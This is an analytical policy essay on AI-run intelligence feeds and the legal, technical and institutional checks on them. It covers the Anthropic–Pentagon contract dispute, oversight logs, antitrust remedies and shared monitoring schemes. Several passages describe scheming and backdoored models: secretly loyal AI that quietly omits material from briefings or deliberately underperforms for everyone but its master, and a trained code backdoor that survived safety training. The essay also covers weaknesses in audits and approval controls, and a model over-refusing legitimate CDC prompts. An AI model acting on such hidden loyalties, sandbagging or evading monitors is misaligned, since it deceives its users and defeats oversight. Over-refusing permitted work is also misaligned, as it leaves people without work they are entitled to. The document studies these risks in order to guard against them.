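Britain has no general AI law, but its Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 regulates what intelligence agencies collect and keep. This includes bulk personal datasets, which are large files mostly about people of no intelligence interest. Agencies normally need approval from both a minister and a judicial commissioner to hold one. A 2024 amendment relaxed this requirement for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Once a commissioner has approved a category, the head of an agency can authorise individual datasets within it. This makes it easier to train AI on large amounts of public material, but also to build an intelligence feed from it. A separate data protection law covers the agencies, but they can set aside many of its provisions where national security requires it.

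### People in other countries

Even the strictest proposal in Washington would protect few of the people in a worldwide feed, because its warrant requirement would apply only to searches for Americans, about 4% of the world's population. The Privacy Act generally covers only citizens and permanent residents. Foreigners have some protection under Executive Order 14086, from 2022, which requires safeguards for everyone's personal information and lets people in approved countries, including EU members, complain to a review body. But a president could revoke the order without Congress.

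Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2020 that the country's foreign intelligence service must respect the privacy of foreigners abroad. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights allowed two people living outside Britain to challenge British interception of their messages. Most domestic laws are weakest at limiting what a government can collect about another country's officials. These rulings reduce what can lawfully be collected, but they bind only governments under those courts' jurisdiction.

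Governments can also get around their own legal limits by sharing data. An agency that may not intercept its citizens' messages could receive them from an ally whose laws treat those citizens as foreigners. In 2015 a British tribunal ruled that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had unlawfully received material from the NSA until the previous year, because the rules governing the exchange had been secret. The tribunal found that the sharing became lawful once the government disclosed some of those rules during the case.

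## Limits on AI developers and on government use of AI

An agency's director could order an AI system to search a feed for something to use against a judge, even if the agency collected every record in it lawfully. A human analyst given the same order might refuse or tell a journalist. Several proposals try to make AI systems refuse too, or to ensure that someone outside the agency learns of the order.

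### Loyal AI, secret loyalties and exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. The paper considers systems that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Whoever controls an intelligence feed could use less capable systems, because current models can already read messages and link records. The paper's three risk factors could therefore matter for a feed before they matter for a coup.

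One risk factor is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a leader. In one scenario, military officials train robots to obey both the law and the head of state without saying which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. An intelligence agency that trained its AI analysts to obey both the law and the director would have the same problem. The director might want obedient software for ordinary reasons, such as speed, and only later decide to misuse it. Better instructions are hard to write because leaders have legitimate authority and the law is often unclear.

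AI could also have a secret loyalty, most likely to an executive at the company that built it. Once the company's internal systems were loyal to that executive, they could build the same loyalty into the next generation, and eventually into systems that governments use. This goes further than a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave on a few chosen inputs, because a secretly loyal model would find its own ways to help the executive. In an intelligence feed, it might pass a minister's questions to the executive or leave a paragraph out of her briefing, which would look like an ordinary mistake.

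Nobody has publicly shown that a deployed model has a secret loyalty. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that giving a prominent model a full secret loyalty without being noticed would still be very difficult. They expect it to become easier once AI does most AI development, because fewer people will be watching.

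The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable systems. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that by 2030 the largest AI company could perform about 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so if AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion human-level copies. Whoever controlled that many AI analysts could assign several to every senior official in the world. Access might also narrow within a company. A chief executive could demand an unmonitored version, arguing that monitoring slows work or creates legal risks.

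These factors can reinforce one another. A secretly loyal model could fully help its master while deliberately performing worse for everyone else, so a feed's clients would get an inferior service without knowing it.

### Rules, audits and shared access

Davidson and colleagues want developers to write rules against such misuse into their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave and guide its training. The rules would require models to follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties or get around a company's security. They also want contracts with governments to contain matching terms.

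A rule against helping with blackmail would be hard to apply to a feed because a security check on a judge and a search for her weaknesses can use the same records. The feed's holder could also split the job, asking about hotel bills in one session and phone locations in another. Davidson and colleagues therefore also want companies to log how people use their models and check the logs for patterns afterwards. They note that this review helps mainly when the misuse takes many requests. Review may suit a feed better than a weapon, since a single order to an armed drone could be disastrous. Gaining leverage over a legislature would take many searches, though one might be enough to ruin a single judge.

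They recommend that independent auditors look for secret loyalties by examining a model's internal workings, its training data and the code used to train it. The best test so far is an experiment published in 2025 by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. An intelligence agency that uses a model through an ordinary commercial service has much the same access as the fourth team. A company far ahead of its auditors might also hide an objective better than these researchers did.

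Internal security should make it harder to insert a secret loyalty into a model. Different teams could write the specification, prepare the training data and train the model, and more than one person could review all the code. The company could also record a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short code calculated from the model's contents that changes if anyone alters the model. Davidson and colleagues stress that these measures have to work against senior executives, who usually have the authority to override them.

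They also want several parties to have access to powerful AI, with different rules for different abilities. The public should usually get systems that are good at strategy, while hacking tools should go first to people who protect important computers. Military research should stay restricted, but more than one government body should oversee it. For a feed, this would mean giving legislators and auditors models as good as the agency's, though they would still need the agency's records to check its work.

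Someone trying to seize power could remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that many people would seize power only if the opportunity arose without their seeking it, and that some protections are hard for one party to remove alone. For example, they say a government can't unilaterally change the terms on which a company supplies its AI. Within a year, however, the US Department of War was trying to force one company to change its terms.

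### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's terms for the department had always ruled out using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no way to see how the department used Claude and no technical means of enforcing them. Despite the limits, the department gave the company a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

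That autumn, during talks about adding Claude to the GenAI.mil platform, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

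Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told defence contractors to stop doing any business with the company. The department made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
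|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's criticism | Because of the contract dispute |
| Winner | Anthropic | The Pentagon, by two votes to one |

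In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could secretly access a deployed model, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI systems whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, but noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

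Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit wrote that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough to support Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, because such training "manipulates" the product whatever the company's motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The court also relied on the possibility that Anthropic could send out altered updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

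Lin's ruling treats the two disputed limits as contract terms, while the appeals court emphasised the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude. Both descriptions can be accurate. A model trained to refuse some requests may also refuse work that its contract allows. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem.

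The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that the government could now call any contractor a supply-chain risk for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials dislike. The National Law Review adds that the court's reasoning might cover a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. The government could use such a power against any supplier that tried to limit an intelligence feed.

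On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the September ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

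### Who should set the limits

Hegseth argued that no supplier should have a veto over the department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses. There is a democratic case for this view, since voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company.

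Anthropic agreed that the department makes military decisions, but argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing laws weren't written to address. The surveillance argument is the important one for a feed. Some agencies already consider it lawful to buy Americans' location records without a warrant, so "all lawful uses" could include using those records to profile any American they choose.

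The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in court. In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Guariglia (2026) welcomes the August ruling but notes that it did not decide whether a company's choices about how customers use its technology are themselves protected speech. The group argues more broadly that people's privacy shouldn't depend on a contract between a company and the Pentagon, because either side can later change its mind. Congress could settle the matter for every supplier, but it has so far left even the purchase of data largely unregulated.

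### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but said the contract kept them out of mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Critics said these terms did not cover purchased data. A few days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an amendment that barred intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. He also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use the models.

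The word "intentional" is open to interpretation. An agency could say that it didn't intend to monitor the Americans whose messages it collects under Section 702. OpenAI said it would keep the models on its own cloud, with its own safety filters and security-cleared staff. If so, OpenAI has more practical control over how the Pentagon uses its models than Anthropic had.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work in February without announcing any exceptions. The public hasn't seen the full text of either company's contract, so comparisons rely mainly on what the companies and officials have said. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, yet OpenAI's announced terms dealt with the same two subjects. The Pentagon's objection may therefore have been less to the limits themselves than to who would interpret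 them.

### Whether a supplier's refusal is a safeguard or a threat

A supplier that can refuse a government also has power over it. If a company cut off an army's feed during a war because it disliked an operation, it would influence the war without a mandate from voters. Musk's refusal to switch on Starlink near Crimea shows that this can happen.

Anthropic had less power of this kind, because the Pentagon had other companies ready to do the work and gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. But being easy to replace also limited the protection that Anthropic's refusal gave to Americans. Suppose each supplier has a 50% chance of refusing an abusive order, independently of the others. With one supplier, the order fails half the time. With four, the chance that they all refuse is

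0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several companies, because one secretly loyal model could then do less damage. That is a good reason to do it, but having several suppliers also makes any one company's refusal a weak safeguard against the government. A leader who wanted an obedient system could look for another company willing to provide one.

An open refusal is also much less dangerous than hidden interference. If a government knows a model's limits before it signs a contract, it can buy another model for the excluded work, but it can't plan around a model that secretly does worse on tasks its maker dislikes. The contract could require the supplier to disclose every restriction in advance and let the government run a fixed, fingerprinted copy that the supplier can't alter remotely. The supplier then couldn't switch off the current version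 during a war, though it could still withhold the next one, which would matter more the faster AI improves.

Refusals by suppliers work best as a delay. They can make a dispute public, as Anthropic's did, and give legislators time to act. A lasting limit has to bind the government no matter which supplier it uses.

### Rules for the government itself

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that companies are badly placed to police governments, partly because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data about how officials use a model. It proposes that legislatures set the rules, and suggests attaching them to the annual defence and intelligence bills.

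Its main proposals for oversight are to log all government use of AI, have software send suspicious cases to a court or congressional committee, and let whistleblowers in national security agencies speak to Congress. It would also give the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, more capacity to examine secret uses of AI. Treating the logs as federal records would make it illegal for officials to destroy them without permission.

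Forethought is also interested in "law-following AI", which would refuse an illegal order even from a president. Nobody has settled which laws such a system should follow or how sure it must be that an order is illegal. If the system ran an intelligence feed, government lawyers might give it a secret opinion that a search was lawful, and it would have no way to check that opinion with a court. Forethought accepts that some of its rules would slow the adoption of AI, but prefers rules that slow it only slightly because a democracy also has to survive foreign competition.

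It is also concerned about a new arrangement for giving the government early access to the most capable models. The arrangement comes from an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers who take part can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

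The order says that it doesn't authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models. A draft in May had set the period of government access at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that even a voluntary scheme creates substantial new government machinery, and that a later president could make the scheme compulsory if Congress or existing law allowed it.

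Early access is useful for defense because officials can find and fix weak software before attackers get a similar model. But the NSA is one of the agencies most likely to hold a worldwide intelligence feed, and the order gives it a central role in choosing which models the government sees first. The order requires suitable limits on use and disclosure without defining them, and it does not mention surveillance.

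A month's lead is short compared with the three to seven months by which open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones, but it could matter much more if AI research accelerated. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimated 40% chance that, once AI fully automates its own development, software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress in four months. At that rate, a month's lead would equal about nine months of ordinary progress.

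### Which controls have been tried

The controls that reformers want inside governments and AI companies have been used in other fields, but there is little public evidence on how well any of them would restrain an AI-run feed.

| Control | Where people have used it | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Logs that reveal tampering | Website security certificates | Recording every AI search of intelligence data |
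| Approval by more than one person | Nuclear weapons, large bank payments | Approvers on whom the holder has files |
| Protected whistleblowing | The 2019 complaint about aid to Ukraine | AI systems that report their own users |
| Outside auditors | Anthropic's experiment with a planted objective | Finding a real secret loyalty in a deployed model |

A tamper-resistant log gives each entry a fingerprint calculated partly from the entry before it. Anyone who changed an entry from last March would also have to change every later fingerprint. A court that kept a copy of the latest fingerprint each day would notice the mismatch. Browsers rely on public logs of this kind to check the certificates that prove a website is genuine. In 2015 Google used them to discover that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission.

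Such a log can show that nobody has altered it, but not that it is complete. The FBI filter that let staff find Americans' messages without recording a reason would have left the log intact. To make the log complete, an agency would have to build its system so that no search could run until it was logged, and outsiders would have to test this. The log would also need protection, because a complete list of an inspector's searches would show the agency what she suspected.

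Joint approval works only if the approvers are willing to say no. Suppose one approver lets 40% of abusive requests through. If a second approver is equally careful and decides independently, 16% get past both. If both depend on the same director for promotion, close to 40% may still get through. The NSA announced a two-person rule for some of its system administrators after Snowden's leaks in 2013, but there is no public measurement of what it prevented. For a feed, at least one approver should work for a different institution, such as a court. Even then, whoever controls the feed could search it for something to use against that approver, so the system should alert an outside inspector whenever anyone looks up an approver's records.

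Whistleblowers need a way to report wrongdoing that their superiors can't block. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld a whistleblower's complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine from Congress, although the intelligence agencies' inspector general had judged it credible and urgent. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following year. Letting officials go straight to a congressional committee would remove one obstacle, but an agency that reads its staff's messages might discover the complaint before the committee received it.

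Software could raise the alarm instead, though false alarms would be a problem too. If the million users of GenAI.mil each asked ten questions a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would produce 1,000 false alerts daily. A committee's staff couldn't read them all, and whoever chose which ones to forward would control what the committee learned.

Outside auditors face a similar difficulty, because they need deep access to a secret system and the agency they are examining usually decides who gets a security clearance. They also need to know that the model they examined is the one officials use every day. They can prove this with a fingerprint of the model, but only if they can compare it with the running system at any time, without asking the agency first.

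## Breaking up, sharing or opening the feed

Audits and approval rules limit what a holder may do with an intelligence feed, but the holder still knows things that nobody else knows. Some reformers want to end that exclusivity by dividing the feed among several owners, sharing it among governments, publishing what it shows, or keeping the records out of any holder's reach.

### Breaking up a company

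If a company has monopolised a market illegally, a court can order it to sell part of its business. With a feed, the effect would depend on how the court divided the data. If both halves of the company kept a full copy, clients could choose between two suppliers, but two organisations would be watching the people in the records. If each half kept different sources, both would see less. A company with ten sources can compare 45 pairs of them, such as phone locations with card payments. Two companies with five sources each can compare only 20 pairs in total. They could compare the other 25 by selling each other data, so the court would have to ban such sales.

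US judges have recently been reluctant to break up technology companies. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised two online advertising markets. Google ran both the largest exchange for advertising space and the software that most publishers used to sell that space. Under a policy called Last Look, Google's exchange could see the best price its rivals had offered before it bid.

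The government wanted Google to sell the exchange, but in September 2026 Brinkema refused to order the sale. She required a "significant causal connection" between Google's illegal conduct and its monopoly, and the government hadn't shown one, according to the National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*. Instead, Google must give rivals equal access to its exchange and let publishers take their data elsewhere. For each advertisement, it must also provide a file that shows the competing prices, any adjustments and why the winner won. A monitor with access to Google's staff and source code will check compliance for six years. A similar order could make the holder of a feed record what it left out of each report, which would help clients detect slanted ones.

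Montoya (2026) objects in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that Google had often replaced one unfair policy with another, and that Brinkema rejected almost all the proposed protections against retaliation. Constantin (2026) reports in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* that the European Commission thought only a partial sale would fix the same conduct.

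Another judge, Amit Mehta, found in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search. He declined to make it sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to give some competitors a one-time snapshot of its search data. In May 2026 any sharing was still months away, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, argues that the shared data must be recent to be useful. If data loses value at the continuous rate used in the earlier model of a holder's lead (0.5 a year), a snapshot would keep about 61% of its value after one year and 5% after six.

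### Separating collection from use

Legislatures can ban a company from running two kinds of business at once, even if it hasn't broken competition law. Lawyers call this structural separation. In 1906 the US Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced, because a railway that owned a coal mine could put rival mines out of business. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests, among other options, keeping cloud companies out of the market for AI models.

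Legislators could bar the company that runs a feed from trading on what it reveals or advising anyone who does. This would mainly reduce the company's power over markets. The EU already bars the largest online platforms from using their business customers' unpublished data to compete with those customers. But a company could evade a trading ban by tipping off a friendly fund, and regulators might take years to notice.

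Competition law doesn't apply to intelligence agencies, but legislators can still separate an agency from its data. After Snowden's leaks showed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, Congress passed a law in 2015 that ended this collection and left the records with the phone companies. The NSA then needed a court's approval to request records connected with a particular target. In 2017 it had orders for only 40 targets but still received more than 500 million call records, including duplicates. The next year it began to delete everything it had collected under the law, because companies had sent it records it had no right to receive. It stopped using the programme in 2019.

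Governments can also avoid depending on one supplier. In 2021 the Pentagon cancelled a cloud contract with Microsoft worth up to $10 billion, and the next year it divided similar work among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. With several suppliers, it is harder for any one of them to threaten to cut off a client or to slant the warnings it receives, unless they all buy their data from the same broker. But a client that sends every question to all of them reveals its worries to more companies.

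### Bargaining over information

People who produce information could refuse to supply a feed unless its holder accepted their terms. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) note that copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero and most of the profit goes to whoever has the money to collect and exploit it. They want trusted organisations to negotiate with AI companies and some state bodies on behalf of journalists, researchers or ordinary users. The terms could cover payment, what the company may do with the data and what it has to report.

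Individuals can't bargain like this because withdrawing one person's data makes almost no difference. In a simple survey of a million people, the typical error rises by only 0.00005% if one person withdraws, but by 41% if half withdraw together.

The main obstacle is that competition authorities may treat such a group as a cartel. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to declare joint bargaining legal, though they concede that a large enough group of workers could become an unhealthy cartel. Danish news publishers set up a joint body to negotiate with technology companies in 2021, so joint bargaining is practical for at least some producers.

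Bargaining would reduce a feed's coverage only where its holder needs someone's consent. It wouldn't stop an agency from intercepting messages or a broker from reselling old records. The negotiating organisation would also hold a large collection of data that someone could steal or misuse. But its private records could help auditors check AI systems, since Vincent and colleagues point out that auditors need material a system hasn't already seen. A ministry could similarly test its supplier's feed by asking about events whose outcome only the ministry knows.

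### France's satellite agency

Governments have considered sharing a feed before. In 1978 the French Government told the United Nations that two countries were collecting the information from observation satellites, and proposed an agency to make it available to everyone. The agency would first analyse images the satellite powers gave it, then receive data directly from their satellites, and finally launch its own. It would check whether countries were obeying disarmament agreements and investigate disputes. The agency would have reduced a satellite power's leverage over countries that couldn't check its claims.

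The plan depended on the countries whose advantage it would remove. At first the agency would see only what they chose to supply. It would also need the consent of any state it investigated unless the Security Council ordered an inquiry, which either the United States or the Soviet Union could veto.

The General Assembly voted 121 to 0 to study the idea, with 18 abstentions. Dorn (1987), in *Peacekeeping Satellites*, says the abstentions came from the United States and the Soviet bloc. Austria's reply, printed in the United Nations' *Monitoring of Disarmament Agreements and Strengthening of International Security* (1979), explains why the idea appealed to other states. Few states could observe the nuclear weapons that threatened them, so the rest distrusted those that could. Austria also hoped an independent agency might correct a mistaken warning before it started a war.

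The United States called the agency "neither feasible nor desirable". It argued that members would never decide anything if they had to agree unanimously on where to point the satellites and who had broken a treaty, and that no state would accept being outvoted on national security. Sharing American images could also reveal what American satellites were able to see, and the agency might cost as much as the whole United Nations. These objections were serious, although the United States had an advantage to protect. The Assembly backed the proposal again in December 1982, by 126 votes to 9 with 11 abstentions (United Nations, *Monitoring of disarmament agreements and strengthening of international security*, 1982), but the agency was never built.

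### Open Skies and other shared monitoring

In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union allow each other to photograph their territory from the air. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called this a "bald espionage plot" to find targets. He had good reason to refuse, because secrecy hid how few long-range weapons he had. Dorn notes that Soviet diplomats also campaigned against spy satellites until 1963, when they dropped their objections, apparently because the Soviet Union had spy satellites of its own.

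About 27 countries signed the Treaty on Open Skies in 1992, and it took effect in 2002. Each member had to accept a fixed number of unarmed flights over its whole territory each year. The United States had a quota of 42, as did Russia and Belarus together, while Portugal had to accept only two. A country could make no more flights over others than it accepted itself. It had to give 72 hours' notice and let the host's staff aboard, and any member could buy a copy of the pictures taken.

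States accepted these terms partly because they were reciprocal and revealed little about anyone's best technology. The rules limited ordinary cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a lorry. Countries without satellites benefited most, because they received evidence that no ally had selected.

The treaty broke down when its strongest members stopped trusting each other. The United States accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia, and left in November 2020. Russia denied breaking the rules and left a year later, after failing to get guarantees that America's allies wouldn't share their pictures with the United States. The treaty still has 32 members, but they no longer include the two countries that most worried the others. The United States gave up less than its allies did, because it had much better pictures from its satellites.

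A network that detects nuclear explosions has lasted better. Countries began building it under the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. It now has about 300 stations and has detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. Every member can receive the data, and each government decides whether an explosion was a nuclear test, which avoids the votes that worried the United States in 1979. But the network measures only a few things, such as shock waves and radioactive particles, which reveal hardly anything about private life. Governments would find it much harder to share intercepted messages.

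Some researchers want democracies to build the most advanced AI together, on the model of Intelsat, the satellite communications organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. Each member could then stop any other from using the AI on its own. But the United States began with about 61% of the votes in Intelsat, so a joint project can still have one dominant owner. Even if the members shared control equally, they would have a monopoly over everyone outside the project.

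### Letting the public investigate

Journalists and volunteers already use satellite images, videos and public records to check what governments say. On 29 August 2021 an American drone destroyed a car in Kabul after drones had followed it for about eight hours. The military said it had stopped an attack by Islamic State, and its top general called the strike "righteous". The *New York Times* interviewed the driver's colleagues and family and obtained security-camera footage from the American aid group where he worked, which showed him filling containers with water. A week after the newspaper published its findings, the military admitted that it had killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

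The military had far more surveillance equipment than the reporters, but the reporters had evidence that the military lacked or had misread. The reporters also needed people in Kabul who could knock on doors, and software could not have replaced those people.

Forethought imagines automated versions of such investigations that anyone could use, along with forecasts as good as a superforecaster's and tools that trace a claim to its source. Members of parliament could check a minister's account of a war within an hour, and small countries could check a larger ally's warnings. These tools would mainly weaken the holder's power to mislead clients and voters. They would do less against blackmail, since a private threat to a judge may leave no public trace.

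Forethought also warns that access to the best AI will probably be unequal, and that powerful groups can use it for surveillance or to fabricate evidence. People may also trust an early tool too much and be slow to replace it with a better one. Even honest investigators make mistakes, as when Reddit users wrongly named a missing student as one of the Boston Marathon bombers in 2013. Better tools could make such false accusations rarer, or only make them more convincing.

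### Answering a question without handing over the records

Encryption protects people by making their records unreadable to everyone who stores them, but a government can pressure its providers. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering British customers its strongest encryption for online backups after the government reportedly demanded access. People can also run an open-weight model on their own computer so that no supplier sees their questions, though the model will be a few months behind the best.

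Sometimes society needs an answer from the hidden records. Researchers use the term structured transparency for methods that answer a permitted question without exposing anything else. Suppose three banks have lent a failing company $20 million, $35 million and $10 million. A regulator needs the total, but none of the banks wants to reveal its own loan. They can use a method called secret sharing:

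1. Each bank splits its loan, in millions, into three numbers below 100. It picks two at random and chooses the third so that the last two digits of their sum equal the loan.
2. It keeps one number and sends one to each of the other banks.
3. Each bank adds the three numbers it now has and publishes the last two digits.
4. The regulator adds the published results and again keeps the last two digits.

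| | Bank A has | Bank B has | Bank C has | Last two digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A's loan | 61 | 87 | 72 | 20 |
| Bank B's loan | 14 | 50 | 71 | 35 |
| Bank C's loan | 93 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Published | 68 | 45 | 52 | 65 |

The regulator learns that the banks have lent $65 million in total. Bank A has seen only the 14 and the 93 from the others, and it can't learn anything about their loans from random numbers like these. The method works as long as the true total is below 100, and real systems use much larger numbers.

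The method has several weaknesses. Banks A and B could together find C's loan by subtracting their own loans from the total. A regulator could also find it by asking for the total of all three loans and then the total of A's and B's, so somebody has to restrict combinations of questions as well as single ones. A bank can also lie about its loan. A government that can order the banks to hand over their books may see no reason to use the method.

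Addition takes almost no computation. In 2015, Estonian researchers used a related system to study ten million tax records and half a million education records without seeing any individual's. Running a language model this way takes far more computation. In 2023, researchers reported that a system called PUMA needed about five minutes to produce one token from a fairly small model. At that speed, a 200-word answer would take nearly a day. Newer systems are faster but still much slower than running a model normally. For now, the method suits totals and simple comparisons better than the open-ended questions people would ask a feed.

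### More watchers or one powerful one

Wider access to a feed weakens a monopoly but gives more people the means to spy. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of seriously abusing its feed in a given year. With 20 independent holders, the chance that at least one will do so that year is 64%.

Supporters of wider access can reply that the number of abuses matters less than whether anyone can stop them. A stalker with a feed can do terrible harm, but the police and courts can still punish him. If a government has the only feed and uses it to control the courts, there may be nobody left who can punish the government.

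Supporters of central control can answer that equal access doesn't produce equal power. Vincent and colleagues make a version of this argument, though they favour bargaining organisations over central control. How much people gain from public information depends on their ability to exploit it, which depends largely on money. A fund with a thousand AI analysts gains more from an open archive than a citizen with one. A single holder is also easier to inspect than a thousand, provided the inspectors are independent, but supporters of openness would reply that a monopolist can undermine that independence.

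Publishing a secret also harms its subject. Suppose eight other parties know the blackmailed judge's secret, and each independently has a 20% chance of revealing it. Even if she complies, the secret has an 83% chance of coming out, so she has little reason to comply. Wider access has made the blackmail fail, but she will probably be ruined.

Openness is therefore much better suited to facts about governments and armies than to facts about private lives, which are safer hidden from everyone. But many records contain both. Pictures with a resolution of 30 centimetres can show a tank without identifying anyone who walks past it, so the countries that negotiated Open Skies could agree on a limit. No such simple limit exists for an official's expense claims, which might reveal a bribe on one line and a visit to a clinic on the next.
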